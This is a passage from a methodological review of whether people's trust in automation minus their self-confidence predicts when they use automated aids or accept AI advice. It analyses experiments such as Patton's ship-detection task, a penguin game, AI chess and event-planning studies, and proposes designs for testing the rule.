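| Correlation with use of the aid | 2 ships | 15 ships | 28 ships | All blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | −.21 | .16 | .31 | .12 |
| Self-confidence | −.30 | −.18 | −.09 | −.28 |
| T − SC | .05 | .31 | .28 | .32 |

Across all blocks, trust minus self-confidence (T − SC) was the best predictor, but it explained only about 10% of the variance in use, compared with 8% for self-confidence alone. If the two ratings had equal variance, these figures imply that they correlated at about .2 and that the best weighted combination of them would have explained about 11%. Weighting the ratings equally therefore lost almost no accuracy, which is also why showing that the weights differ would take such a large experiment.

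The restriction weakened prediction more in the blocks with 2 ships. T − SC barely correlated with use there, even though self-confidence predicted use slightly better than it did overall. Participants who trusted the aid more also tended to use it less, so the effects of the two ratings nearly cancelled out in the subtraction. The negative correlation for trust may be due to chance, since only about 40 people made choices with 2 ships. It does differ significantly from the correlation of .31 with 28 ships (p ≈ .02), but this compares the two extremes.

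When Patton added the number of ships to the regression, self-confidence still predicted use, with a weight of −0.45, but trust no longer did. She suggests that the effect of trust was not independent of task load, since trust was somewhat higher with more ships. The loss of significance is weak evidence that trust doesn't matter, because the effect of trust had only just been significant before (p = .03) and a small drop was enough to make it non-significant.

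### What subtraction does to measurement error

Patton also worried about the difference score itself, citing warnings by Cronbach (1958) and Edwards (1994). The reliability of a rating is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between people; the rest is noise. A difference score can be less reliable than the two ratings behind it, because subtracting one from the other removes the real variation they share but keeps the noise from both.

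Suppose that both ratings have a variance of 1, reliabilities of r11 and r22, and a correlation of r12 with each other. If their errors are unrelated, the real variance of the difference is r11 + r22 − 2r12 and its total variance is 2 − 2r12. Its reliability is therefore:

(r11 + r22 − 2r12) / (2 − 2r12)

If the trust and self-confidence scales have equal variances, each have a reliability of .8, and correlate at .5, the difference between them has a reliability of (1.6 − 1) / (2 − 1), or .6. A true correlation of .40 with automation use would then appear as .36 for either scale alone and as .31 for the difference.

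The more closely the two ratings correlate, the less reliable their difference is. Patton's figures imply a correlation of about .2, at which the difference between the same two scales would have a reliability of .75, only slightly worse than either scale alone. Williams and colleagues found a similar correlation among 340 participants who played a computer game with optional assistance. Among trials with similar performance and the same choice about assistance, self-confidence was 2.4 points higher for every ten extra points of trust, and trust was 3.4 points higher for every ten extra points of self-confidence. Together these slopes imply a correlation of about .28.

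Subtraction can also remove differences in how people use the rating scale. Some people give high ratings to everything, including themselves. If one participant rates the aid at 4 and herself at 3, and another rates the aid at 3 and himself at 2, they may see the same advantage in the aid and differ only in how generously they rate. T − SC is 1 for both, while either rating alone would separate them.

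To avoid subtraction, Patton asked participants how much they agreed that "The automation is better than me at this task" and that "I am better than the automation at this task". She reverse-scored the second answer and averaged the two. This direct comparison correlated with use at .24, less than the .32 for T − SC.

Noise in the answers is an unlikely explanation, because answers to the two statements correlated at .79, which implies a reliability of about .88 for their average. The gap between .24 and .32 could easily be chance in a sample this size. The questions may also have measured something narrower than a trust questionnaire does. They asked who was better at the task, whereas a trust questionnaire can also measure whether people feel comfortable depending on the aid. Someone might admit that the aid finds more ships than she does and still not want to depend on it.

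### When self-confidence changes how much trust matters

Both the restricted model and the version with two weights assume that a point of trust adds the same amount to the log-odds however self-confident a person is. Patton found evidence against this when she added an interaction between trust and self-confidence to her regression. The interaction's coefficient was −0.40 (SE = 0.15, p < .01).

A negative interaction means that trust matters less to people who are more sure of themselves. If trust has a weight of 0.39 for someone with average self-confidence, for example, the weight would be 0.79 for someone one point less confident and about zero for someone one point more confident. This is plausible, because someone who is certain she can find the hostile ship herself doesn't need to consider whether the aid is any good. The interaction is stronger evidence against the formula than the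 small difference between the two weights.

Williams and colleagues found the opposite pattern. Their participants steered a penguin across the screen past six obstacles, ten times. Before each trial, they chose whether to turn on an assistant, which multiplied their mouse movements by a factor between 0.7 and 1.5. After each trial they rated their trust and self-confidence from 0 to 100. Williams and colleagues then fitted a model in which each person is always in a state of either high or low trust and either high or low self-confidence. The model gives these probabilities of turning the assistant on:

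| | Low trust | High trust |
|---|---|---|
| Low self-confidence | 51% | about 50% |
| High self-confidence | 10% | 89% |

The rule correctly predicts that people with low trust and high self-confidence will use the assistant least. It also predicts that people who are low on both will use it about as much as people who are high on both, since T − SC is near zero for each group. But in the model, their use differs by 38 percentage points. Trust makes a very large difference to confident people here and none to unconfident ones, whereas in Patton's data it mattered most to people with little self-confidence.

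The bottom row of the table is more credible than the top one. The model infers trust from behaviour, not from the trust ratings, and the researchers labelled as "high trust" the states that went with more reliance. Among people with low self-confidence, the two states have almost identical rates of reliance, so the researchers had little basis for deciding which to call "high trust". The participants' own ratings support part of the result, because those who rated both trust and self-confidence highly often used the assistant.

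The wording of the self-confidence question may explain why. Williams and colleagues told participants that self-confidence meant confidence in oneself and in one's powers and abilities, which is broader than confidence in playing without the assistant. A participant who did well with the assistant on might have rated both it and herself highly, and kept using it. But this can't be the whole explanation, because with trust and performance held constant, self-confidence was about 5 points lower after trials with the assistant on.

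Williams and colleagues also tested how well trust minus self-confidence (T − SC) separated trials with the assistant on from trials with it off. T − SC had an area under the curve of 0.58, compared with 0.72 for their own model. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen trial with the assistant on scores higher than a randomly chosen trial with it off, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

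This shows that T − SC predicted poorly in the game, but not that subtraction was the reason. Williams and colleagues' model has 152 free parameters and also uses changes in performance, the kind of assistance and each person's earlier choices. The fairest test would compare T − SC with a formula that gives the same two ratings separate weights. Williams and colleagues say they can't tell from the scores which feature of their model accounts for the difference.

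Their test also ignored that some people like using automation more than others do. Lee had allowed for this in the plant by including individual biases. T − SC could predict well when a particular person will switch and still predict badly which of two people will use the automation more. An operator who dislikes automation and one who likes it may choose differently with identical ratings, even though each becomes more willing to use it as T − SC rises.

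### Experiments in which self-confidence predicted nothing

In Patton's experiment, self-confidence was the better predictor. She contrasts this with an experiment by Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in which trust predicted reliance and self-confidence did not.

Wiczorek and Meyer had 80 students in Tel Aviv inspect products for faults, judging each product by the length of the bars in a picture. The students first worked alone for 60 trials, then practised with an aid that recommended passing or rejecting each product, and finally used it for 200 trials. The aid was right 90% of the time for half of the students and 70% of the time for the other half. Working alone, the students had a sensitivity corresponding to about 81% correct, so the 90% aid was better than they were and the 70% aid was worse. Half of each group learned after every decision whether it had been right.

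The students rated their self-confidence after working alone and their trust in the aid after practising with it, both on five-point scales. Trust correlated at .31 with how far they followed the aid's recommendations to pass a product, but not with how far they followed those to reject one. Self-confidence did not correlate with how far they followed either kind of recommendation.

Average ratings also fitted the rule badly. Students with the weaker aid rated their trust in it at 2.5 on average, while the average confidence rating was about 3.5. Under the popular form of the rule, they should have ignored the aid. They still followed it to some extent and did worse than they had alone. Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that people treat an aid as a teammate, so they feel they should take some of its advice and also contribute something themselves.

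But the experiment was a much better test of trust than of self-confidence. Randomly giving students a good or a bad aid produced large differences in trust. The students all did the same manual task and were about equally good at it, so their self-confidence was less likely to vary for reasons that should affect reliance. And if the true correlation between self-confidence and reliance was −.28, as in Patton's data, an experiment with 80 people had about a 30% chance of failing to detect it.

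The evidence for trust is also weaker than it looks. Students with the better aid trusted it more and followed it more. Judging by the published tests, this group difference alone could produce a correlation of up to about .29 between trust and reliance, even if trust made no difference among students with the same aid. As in the route-planning experiment, the aid's record may have affected trust and reliance separately.

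Moray, Inagaki and Itoh (2000) also found an effect on trust but not on self-confidence. Their operators dealt with time-critical faults in a simulation based on a real heat exchanger, and the reliability of the automation differed between groups. Operators with more reliable automation trusted it more, but its reliability did not affect their self-confidence.

This is consistent with the rule, which doesn't require the machine's reliability to change a person's opinion of her own skill. But it makes the rule harder to test, because T − SC predicts use exactly as well as trust alone while self-confidence stays constant. In Patton's third experiment, trust was the rating that barely changed. Whichever rating an experiment causes to vary will tend to predict use better, even if people always give the two equal weight. Patton's results may therefore differ from Wiczorek and Meyer's more because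 the experimenters changed different things than because people decided differently.

### How the two ratings affect each other

The same three researchers had earlier studied an automated system that could change how much it did by itself and, in an emergency, act without asking. Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999) report in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety* that trust fell when the automation made a mistake, and also when operators disagreed with it, even if it was right. An operator who is wrongly sure of her own diagnosis will therefore lose trust in automation that has made no mistake. T − SC would then count her overconfidence twice, as high self-confidence and as low trust.

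Other experiments suggest that self-confidence can help people judge a machine. Rittenberg and colleagues (2024) asked 98 people to decide whether pictures made of blue and orange squares were mostly blue or mostly orange. The colors were split 51 to 49, so the task was hard. An automated aid recommended an answer, and its reliability either rose from 50% to 100% over six blocks of 50 trials or fell from 100% to 50%. Participants rated their trust and self-confidence every ten trials, but never learned whether they or the aid had been right.

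Trust fell in both groups, even though one group's aid was improving. But trust depended more on the aid's reliability when self-confidence was higher. Rittenberg and colleagues suggest that confident participants may have felt better able to assess the aid. In a second experiment, with 49 people and an aid that started at 70%, trust rose over the first four blocks and self-confidence rose throughout. When both ratings rise, T − SC may hardly change, even though the aid has become much better.

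These experiments did not directly measure whether people followed the aid. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) measured this in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, using the same task and analysing data from 80 people. Participants answered, saw the aid's recommendation and then gave a final answer, and the researchers counted how often they switched to the aid's answer when it disagreed with their first answer. Switching rose by about 2 percentage points per block when the aid was improving and fell by about 3 points when it was getting worse. Neither trend was significant by itself, but the two groups differed reliably. Neither trust nor self-confidence changed detectably.

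This result may be a less serious problem for the rule than it seems. Behaviour changed while T − SC apparently stayed the same, but people could produce that change without weighing advice differently. When the aid is always right, it disagrees with them only when they are wrong, and people are probably less sure of their wrong answers. Suppose a participant is right 70% of the time, and switches to the aid's answer in 20% of disagreements when she is right and 40% when she is wrong. With an aid that is right half the time, she is wrong in 30% of disagreements and switches in 26% of them. With a perfect aid, she is wrong in all of them and switches in 40%. She switches more often with the more reliable aid, although her trust and general self-confidence are constant.

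*The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (Holland and Neyedli, 2025) tested Holland and colleagues' idea that feedback might help people adjust their ratings. Another 80 participants did the colour task and learned the correct answer after every trial, but their ratings still did not follow the aid's reliability. People who started with the perfect aid trusted it more throughout, as if their first impression had lasted, and self-confidence was similar in both groups. Performance did follow reliability, so participants were presumably still using the recommendations.

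Feedback on every trial should have made changes in the aid easy to see, so a lack of information doesn't explain why trust stayed flat. People may have stopped paying attention to how well the aid was doing, as Holland and Neyedli suggest. Answering the same two questions 30 times may also have led people to repeat their earlier ratings. In that case, frequent ratings would be a poor measure of what people thought at the time, and the rule would appear to fail because the researchers asked so often.

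### Changing both ratings at once

An experimenter could compare the explanations by varying trust and self-confidence separately and then together. She could change trust by giving people a more or less accurate aid to practise with, and self-confidence by using the same reference-group feedback that could separate the effects of difficulty. The table shows what the illustrative operator (a = −0.5, b = 0.8) would do if her choice depended on both ratings equally, on trust alone or on self-confidence alone. Before either rating changes, the operator has a 38% chance of using the automation.

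| What determines her choice | Trust rises by 1 point | Self-confidence falls by 1 point | Both rise by 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| T − SC | 57% | 57% | 38% |
| Trust alone | 57% | 38% | 57% |
| Self-confidence alone | 38% | 57% | 21% |

The last column is the most useful because only the equal-weights rule predicts no change there. With one choice per person, about 180 people per condition would be enough to estimate that change to within 10 percentage points. That would be precise enough to distinguish the three rows, but not to detect a gap as small as the one between Patton's two weights.

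The two ratings also need the same unit. If a point on the trust scale represents a bigger difference in opinion than a point on the self-confidence scale, the weights will differ even if people compare themselves with the machine as the rule says. One solution is to ask participants how many of the next 20 trials the aid would get right and how many they would get right without it. Both answers are in trials, so subtracting the second from the first gives the advantage they expect from the aid. But these questions leave out the parts of trust unrelated to accuracy, so the experimenter should also include an ordinary trust scale and check whether it improves the prediction.

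Testing the interaction requires people at all four combinations of high and low trust and self-confidence, including high trust with high self-confidence, which posed a problem for the rule in the penguin game. If each person makes several choices, the experimenter can also estimate individual biases and check whether the weights are the same within people as between them. She could fit the formula with one weight, with two weights and with an interaction to most of the participants, then test how well each version predicts the choices of the rest. An extra coefficient nearly always improves the fit to the data used to estimate it, so only better predictions for new people would justify giving up the simple difference.

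## Does the rule cover advice, including advice from AI?

People who receive advice often have their own answer before they decide, as in the memory experiment by Yang and colleagues. That makes advice a harder test of the rule than a switch between two modes, because people may be certain about one question and guess at the next. They can also accept only part of the advice.

### The rule for a single piece of advice

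Applied to a single case, the rule says that people accept advice when they are more confident that it is right than they are in their own answer. As a formula:

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b(C_AI − C_self))))

C_AI is a person's confidence in a particular piece of advice, and C_self is her confidence in the answer she reached alone. Both depend on her overall trust and self-confidence, and on the details of the case.

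Suppose a trainee doctor is right about 65% of X-rays, an AI system is right about 80%, and she knows both figures. Her overall trust exceeds her overall self-confidence. On one X-ray, she is 90% sure that she sees a fracture, because she has treated many like it, but the AI finds none. Assume that half of these X-rays show fractures, that her confidence is accurate, and that her errors are unrelated to the AI's. The odds that she is right are then:

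(0.90 / 0.10) × (0.20 / 0.80) = 2.25

She has a 69% chance of being right, so she should keep her own answer. If the AI's confidence about this particular X-ray were 95%, and that confidence were also accurate, the odds that she is right would be 0.47 and she should accept its answer. Under these assumptions, the more confident of two conflicting answers is always more likely to be right.

Now suppose she is 90% sure about a third of X-rays and close to guessing (52.5%) about the rest, for an average of 65%. If she compares her self-confidence with her trust in the AI on each X-ray, she will be right about 83% of the time, against 80% if she always follows the AI. She will also reject the AI's answer in about a fifth of their disagreements, and an experimenter with only her overall ratings might mistake this for a manual bias. Similarly, someone who trusts herself more overall can sensibly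 follow a weaker adviser on a question she finds hard. This may partly explain why Wiczorek and Meyer's students followed an aid they trusted less than themselves.

Numerical advice causes a different problem because people can follow it partly, while the formula only covers accepting or rejecting it. If a builder expects a job to take 100 days, an AI estimates 140, and he settles on 110, he has moved a quarter of the way towards the advice. Keeping some of his own estimate doesn't necessarily make him overconfident, because a combination can be more accurate than the AI's estimate alone, even if the AI is better at estimating. If neither estimate is biased, their errors are unrelated, and his errors are typically twice as large as the AI's, the most accurate combination gives the AI's estimate a weight of 80%.

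### Chess moves and income predictions

Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves* that people's self-confidence determined whether they accepted an AI's chess moves, while their confidence in the AI did not. The 100 participants each solved 30 puzzles, and for each one they chose a move, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final move. For half of them, the AI gave good suggestions 80% of the time in the first 20 puzzles and 20% of the time in the last 10. The other half had the poor AI first.

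This result is stronger evidence against the trust half of the rule than Patton's ship experiment, in which trust barely varied. Here the AI's accuracy changed by 60 percentage points, which should have changed people's trust in it considerably.

But Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Data on human decision, feedback, and confidence* that participants rated how good they and the AI were at making good chess moves after each puzzle. These ratings did not measure confidence in particular moves, and a weak player may still be sure that she has found a winning move. Participants could also judge the AI's suggestion by looking at the board. Someone who can see that a move loses her queen doesn't need to know how often the AI is right, so overall trust may matter less once people have seen the advice.

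Chong and colleagues also found that people often blamed themselves for the AI's mistakes and kept relying on a poor AI. The feedback may have encouraged this, because participants learned whether their final move was good but not whether the move they had abandoned was better. The rule can produce the same cycle when bad advice lowers self-confidence more than trust. If trust falls by one point and self-confidence by two, T − SC rises by one point. For the illustrative operator (a = −0.5, b = 0.8), starting from equal ratings, the bad advice would raise the chance of accepting the next suggestion from 38% to 57%.

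Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, measured confidence case by case. They asked 94 people to predict from short profiles whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants gave an answer and their confidence in it, saw the AI's prediction and then gave a final answer. Their final answers were wrong more often when they had initially been sure of a wrong answer or unsure of a right one. People whose confidence matched their accuracy less well also tended to make more errors, both when the AI was right (a correlation of .40) and when it was wrong (.34).

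The rule would produce this pattern, because people keep wrong answers when they are too confident and give up right ones when they are not confident enough. However, the measures of reliance partly reflect skill. If a participant's first answer matched the AI's wrong answer, Ma and colleagues counted her as over-reliant, although the AI had not changed her mind. Less accurate people would therefore seem to rely on the AI badly, and they would also seem poorly calibrated if they were as confident as everyone else.

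In a later experiment, Ma and colleagues helped people calibrate their self-confidence. Participants then rejected less of the correct advice but accepted as much incorrect advice as before. The rule could explain this if most participants had been overconfident. Calibration would then mainly have lowered their self-confidence, and lower self-confidence makes people more willing to accept advice, whether or not it is right.

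### Asking a chatbot for a plan

*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) is the closest match to the original rule among studies of AI advice. It measured both kinds of confidence before each decision. In the first study, 200 Americans planned four events, including a camping trip and an office recruitment event. Before each one, they rated their confidence in planning it themselves and in using generative AI to plan it, from 1 to 7. They could then click to see a plan GPT-4 had written in advance, and use as much of it as they liked. The most complete plan for each event won $10.

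Participants asked for the AI's plan 81% of the time. In a logistic regression, one standard deviation more confidence in the AI added 1.64 to the log-odds of asking (standard error 0.27), and one standard deviation more self-confidence subtracted 1.68 (standard error 0.32). For someone with an 81% chance of asking, that much extra confidence in the AI would raise the chance to about 96%, and that much extra self-confidence would lower it to about 44%.

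The two weights have opposite signs and almost the same size, as the rule requires. They add up to −0.04, with a 95% interval from about −0.86 to 0.78 if the errors in the two estimates are independent. So the weights may be equal, but one rating could also count for 50% more than the other. The weights are per standard deviation, so they would be equal per rating point only if both ratings had the same standard deviation. Colombatto and colleagues found no interaction between the two ratings, whereas Patton found one and Williams and colleagues found one in the opposite direction.

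About a third of the participants had never used generative AI, so some of the ratings were partly guesses. Much of the evidence comes from differences between people, because 126 participants asked for every plan and 16 asked for none. The study is therefore better evidence about who seeks advice than about when a given person does.

Participants asked for the AI's plan before seeing it, so asking is more like turning on Patton's truck alert than accepting a chess move. How much of the plan they copied is a better measure of acceptance. Colombatto and colleagues scored the similarity between each participant's plan and the AI's from 0 to 1. Among people who had asked for the AI's plan, one standard deviation more confidence in the AI raised similarity by 0.02, and one standard deviation more self-confidence lowered it by 0.03. Both effects are statistically reliable and in the direction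 the rule predicts, but small. People with little confidence in the AI had often not asked for its plan, so those who did ask probably differed less in their confidence in it. Many of them also copied nearly everything, and 53% of their plans had a similarity score above 0.8.

Colombatto and colleagues suggest that confidence in the AI mattered in event planning but not in chess because planning is more complex and a written plan gives people more information about the AI than a chess move does. Another explanation is that chess players could judge each suggestion for themselves, while the planners had little to go on except their opinion of the AI, because they either had not seen its advice or did not examine it closely. The researchers had secretly removed an important step from each AI plan, and only 15% of the plans by people who had seen the AI's version included that step, compared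 with 30% of the plans by people who had declined it.

The decision also changed the ratings. Participants who declined the AI's plan became more confident in themselves, and those who asked for it became more confident in the AI. If the researchers had collected ratings only afterwards, T − SC would have seemed to predict the choice better than it did. In a second study, they randomly assigned 300 people to see the AI's plans or not. Seeing the plans raised confidence in the AI, but the increase did not carry over to a later event that everyone planned alone. This is some evidence against the self-reinforcing habit that Gao and Lee described in the plant, though participants had seen only two AI plans.

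### Confidence in a particular answer

An analysis in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) comes closer to the single-case version of the rule. Participants answered a problem and rated their confidence in that answer on a five-point scale before seeing the AI's answer. Each extra point of confidence multiplied the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 0.58 (95% interval 0.45 to 0.75), after adjusting for whether each answer was correct. At that rate, someone with a 50% chance of adopting the AI's answer at the middle of the scale would have a chance of about 75% at the bottom and 25% at the top.

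Each point of self-confidence subtracts 0.54 from the log-odds. Patton's estimate for people choosing whether to turn on an aid was 0.53, also on a five-point scale. The match may be a coincidence, since her participants rated their general ability at the task rather than their confidence in a particular answer. Still, the weights should be similar if the same curve describes both switching and advice. The 2026 analysis was exploratory, and it supports only the self-confidence half of the rule because it did not include confidence in the AI.

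Many AI systems display a confidence level with each answer. This seems to give users the figure they need for C_AI, but it may also change C_self. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, asked 270 people to make 120 income predictions each: 40 alone, 40 with an AI and 40 alone again. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its stated confidence averaged 80.4%. Participants were right 64% of the time without its help.

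While working with the AI, participants' average self-confidence moved closer to the AI's stated confidence (a standardised difference of 0.42). They always rated their own answer before seeing the AI's, so they were not copying its confidence on the same question. Some of the shift remained when they worked alone again. The shift was smaller when participants learned after each prediction whether they had been right. It did not depend reliably on whether the AI advised them, shared the decision or made the decision itself.

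For most participants, moving towards the AI meant becoming more confident without becoming more accurate. Suppose the illustrative operator trusts an AI one point more than herself, and her self-confidence then rises by 0.6 points. Her chance of accepting its advice falls from 57% to about 46%, although neither has become better or worse at the task. This account fits Li and colleagues' finding that, among people who used the AI as an adviser, those with poorly calibrated self-confidence rejected more of its correct advice and accepted less of its incorrect advice.

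However, every group saw an AI with the same average confidence, and no group made all 120 predictions alone. Most participants began less confident than the AI, so a rise in confidence from practice would have looked much like alignment with the AI. Showing different groups an AI with high or low stated confidence would separate the two explanations. If the alignment is real, researchers can't assume that changing the AI's stated confidence affects trust without also affecting self-confidence.

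### Confidence and critical thinking at work

For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week, and collected 936 real examples of that use instead of setting laboratory tasks. For each example, participants said whether they had thought critically. They also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence in the AI's ability to do the task, in their own ability to do it without AI, and in their ability to evaluate the AI's output.

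Participants reported thinking critically in 59% of the examples. Each extra point of confidence in the AI halved the odds that they did (a coefficient of −0.69), while each extra point of self-confidence raised the odds by about 30% (0.26). Both effects are in the direction expected under the rule, if thinking critically means relying less on the AI. But the coefficient for confidence in the AI was more than twice as large as the one for self-confidence, which fits poorly with a rule based on the simple difference between trust and self-confidence.

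But more critical thinking doesn't necessarily mean less reliance, since someone can check an AI's draft carefully and then use every word, or reject it without much thought. The answers also describe what people remembered and were willing to report, not what researchers observed. Because every example came from a task in which the person had used AI, the survey can't show how confidence affects whether people use AI at all.

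Confidence in evaluating the AI's output was also associated with more critical thinking (0.31). This confidence resembles drivers' confidence in monitoring automation. A lawyer who can't draft a contract in French may still be able to check one, which gives her a reason not to accept everything the AI writes.

The survey results also support using specific ratings rather than general ones. Once the analysis included confidence in the AI for the task at hand, overall trust in generative AI had no detectable relationship with critical thinking. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) similarly notes that in earlier work, people's general propensity to trust did not predict their reliance on AI. It proposes testing whether trust after one problem predicts acceptance of advice on the next. General attitudes may still affect how people respond to a particular system. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*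 (2023), which studied identification decisions in national security, confidence in a specific algorithm mattered less for people with little general trust in AI.

### Logistics experts who overrode correct decisions

Professionals who use the same system for years have far more evidence about it, and about themselves, than someone who tries a chatbot in an experiment. *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (2025) describes interviews with logistics experts who had worked with an AI planning system for several years. The experts knew the system's flaws but came to trust it anyway. Its developers' frequent attempts to improve it interrupted the building of that trust. This makes sense, because a user's experience with the old version is a less reliable guide to the updated one.

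Experts overrode correct AI decisions to protect their colleagues' well-being, and this is the finding that fits the rule least well. For example, a planner might reject the AI's schedule, even though it is the most efficient, because it gives a tired driver another long route. She could do this without believing that she is better at scheduling than the AI.

One way to reconcile this with the rule is to use Lee and See's definition of trust, which is in terms of the person's own goals. If one of her goals is to look after the driver, she can be confident that the schedule is efficient and still doubt that it will achieve what she wants. Her trust in the schedule is then lower than her confidence in her own alternative, and the rule correctly predicts that she will override it.

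But researchers could explain any override this way if they work out the person's goals after seeing what she did. To test the rule fairly, they would have to ask beforehand how confident she is that each schedule is efficient and that each is acceptable for the drivers. If her ratings of acceptability predict her choices, the rule works once the ratings cover all her goals. If she overrides the AI even when she rates its schedule higher on both, something else is responsible, such as wanting colleagues to see that she stood up for them.

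*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points to a similar difficulty with personal and moral advice, which may have no single correct answer. It cites earlier findings that people may accept AI advice despite reservations about the system. If nobody can say what would make advice correct, people may mean different things when they rate their confidence that it is "right."

Patricia Kahr's doctoral thesis, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), combines interviews with logistics professionals and four laboratory studies. It concludes that trust and reliance are related but change differently over time. The rule can explain that difference only if self-confidence also changed. The interviews neither confirm nor refute the rule for professionals, because they offer no paired ratings of trust and self-confidence to compare with decisions.

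### Testing switching and advice together

The results on AI advice support different parts of the rule:

| Work | Outcome | More confidence in the AI | More self-confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chong and colleagues | Accepting a chess move | No clear effect | Less acceptance |
| Colombatto and colleagues | Asking for a plan | More requests | Fewer requests |
| Colombatto and colleagues | Copying the plan | Slightly more copying | Slightly less copying |
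| *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* | Adopting the AI's answer | Not in the analysis | Less adoption |
| Lee and colleagues | Reported critical thinking | Less critical thinking | More critical thinking |

Self-confidence has the expected effect in every row, but the effect of confidence in the AI is less consistent. Only Colombatto and colleagues found both effects on behaviour they observed directly. The experiments differ in the task, in the wording and timing of the ratings, and in whether people had seen the advice when they decided. Any of these differences could explain why the results for trust vary.

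One experiment could hold the task and the AI constant and change only the point at which people decide. For example, participants might classify X-rays under three conditions. In the first, they choose before seeing an X-ray whether to classify it themselves or leave it to the AI, much as a plant operator chooses a controller. In the second, they give their own answer and then choose whether to replace it with the AI's answer, which they haven't seen. In the third, they see the AI's answer before choosing.

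Before each choice, participants would estimate the chance that they are right and the chance that the AI is right. In the third condition, they would do this before seeing the AI's answer, so that their ratings are comparable to those in the second. The researchers would then compare choices on X-rays where the participant and the AI disagree, and estimate a separate weight for each rating.

If the same bias and weights predict choices in all three conditions, one rule covers both switching and advice. If people keep more of their own answers in the second condition than a rule fitted to the first would predict from their ratings, having an answer makes them reluctant to give it up. That would change the bias, a, but not how people compare confidence. If the weight on confidence in the AI shrinks only in the third condition, people are judging the advice itself rather than relying on their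 opinion of the adviser, which would explain the chess result.

The researchers could also use truthful feedback to change participants' self-confidence, as in the experiments proposed in the last two sections. *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025) considers shaping self-confidence to improve decisions, and the same approach could also test the rule. If people who become more confident keep more of their own answers in all three conditions, by the amount their ratings predict, then self-confidence works the same way for advice as for a switch.

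## How large and repeatable the effect is

Estimates of how well trust and self-confidence predict automation use vary widely. In John Lee's model of operators in the pasteurization plant, trust, self-confidence and a personal bias accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in use. When Patton had people look for a hostile ship, trust minus self-confidence accounted for about 10%. But Lee followed each operator from trial to trial, whereas Patton's figure also reflects differences between people, so the same behaviour can look much more predictable in Lee's analysis than in Patton's.

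### One set of choices, two answers

Suppose three operators each run a plant three times. The numbers are invented.

| Operator | T − SC on each run | Time in automatic on each run | Average T − SC | Average time in automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3, −2, −1 | 40%, 60%, 80% | −2 | 60% |
| B | −1, 0, 1 | 10%, 30%, 50% | 0 | 30% |
| C | 1, 2, 3 | 40%, 60%, 80% | 2 | 60% |

Each operator follows the rule perfectly, spending 20 percentage points more time in automatic for every point her T − SC rises, so the correlation within each person is 1. But the correlation between the three operators' averages is zero, because A likes automation more than you would expect from her ratings and B likes it less. If a researcher pools all nine runs without separating them by operator, the correlation is .34, and T − SC explains 11% of the variance. It explains all of the variance once the researcher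 includes a separate bias for each operator.

The biases would explain 43% of the variance in this example even without any ratings, so the percentages from the plant don't measure the effect of trust and self-confidence alone. John Lee's model also used earlier trials to predict later ones. If an operator's use of automation on one trial correlates at .8 with her use on the next, past use alone explains 64% of the variance. The ratings contribute only what they add to a model that already includes past use and bias.

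The right correlation depends on the purpose. A designer who wants to know when an operator will take back control needs the within-person correlation, while an employer who wants to know which of two new operators will leave the automation off needs the between-person correlation.

Most of the later evidence reflects differences between people, or mixes them with changes within each person. Wiczorek and Meyer's correlations compare people, as do those from Patton's second experiment, because each participant gave only one set of ratings. In her third experiment, Patton combined several blocks from each person, and Williams and colleagues combined trials from everyone who played the penguin game. Colombatto and colleagues' results come largely from differences between people, and Kantowitz and colleagues reported only group averages.

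### How little the first correlations can tell

The plant researchers studied a few operators for a long time, which is a sensible way to learn how one person's trust changes after a fault. With so few operators, though, they could learn little about how people differ.

The summary of Muir and Moray's *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (1996) reports a high positive correlation between trust and use. Patton lists correlations of .71 for their second experiment and −.16 for the other, each with six people. With six independent observations, a correlation of .71 is compatible with a true value from about −.24 to .97. The difference between the two correlations is not statistically significant (p ≈ .20).

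More runs per person would not solve this problem, because a hundred runs by one operator can only measure that operator's habits more precisely.

Lee and Moray first suggested the rule to explain results they had already seen. John Lee's later experiments supported it with new data, which makes it more credible than a pattern noticed once, but they came from the same research group and used the same plant and the same kind of model.

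### What other studies found about trust and reliance

*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), which is also the first chapter of Patton's dissertation, reviews how closely trust ratings match behaviour and concludes that the average correlation across people was quite low. The review included published studies that measured trust with a questionnaire and separately recorded whether people used the automation or agreed with it. It excluded studies that reported only people's accuracy, because someone can be accurate without relying on the aid.

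Patton's dissertation gives the average correlation between trust and behavior as .15, .13 and .11 in different places. The 25 correlations in its table between trust and use, reliance or compliance (following an aid's alerts) have a simple average of .15. Adding four correlations between trust and how closely people monitored the automation lowers the average to .11. The discrepancy hardly matters, since trust explains only about 1% to 2% of the variance in behavior at any of these values.

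The studies behind the average also differ widely, with correlations from −.23 to .71, and small samples explain only part of that range. One group of 120 people had a correlation of .44 and another of 98 had −.22, a gap about five times its standard error. Something about the tasks, the aids or the questionnaires must have changed the relationship. One paper, Chien and colleagues (2020), also supplies five of the 25 correlations, and these would get about half of the total weight if the average weighted each correlation by sample size.

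Only six of the correlations concern people using automation rather than following an aid's advice or alerts. They average .07, but they come from about 50 people in three papers, two of which are the plant studies by Muir and Moray and by Lee and Moray. The review is therefore much better evidence about advisory automation than about the kind of choice the rule came from.

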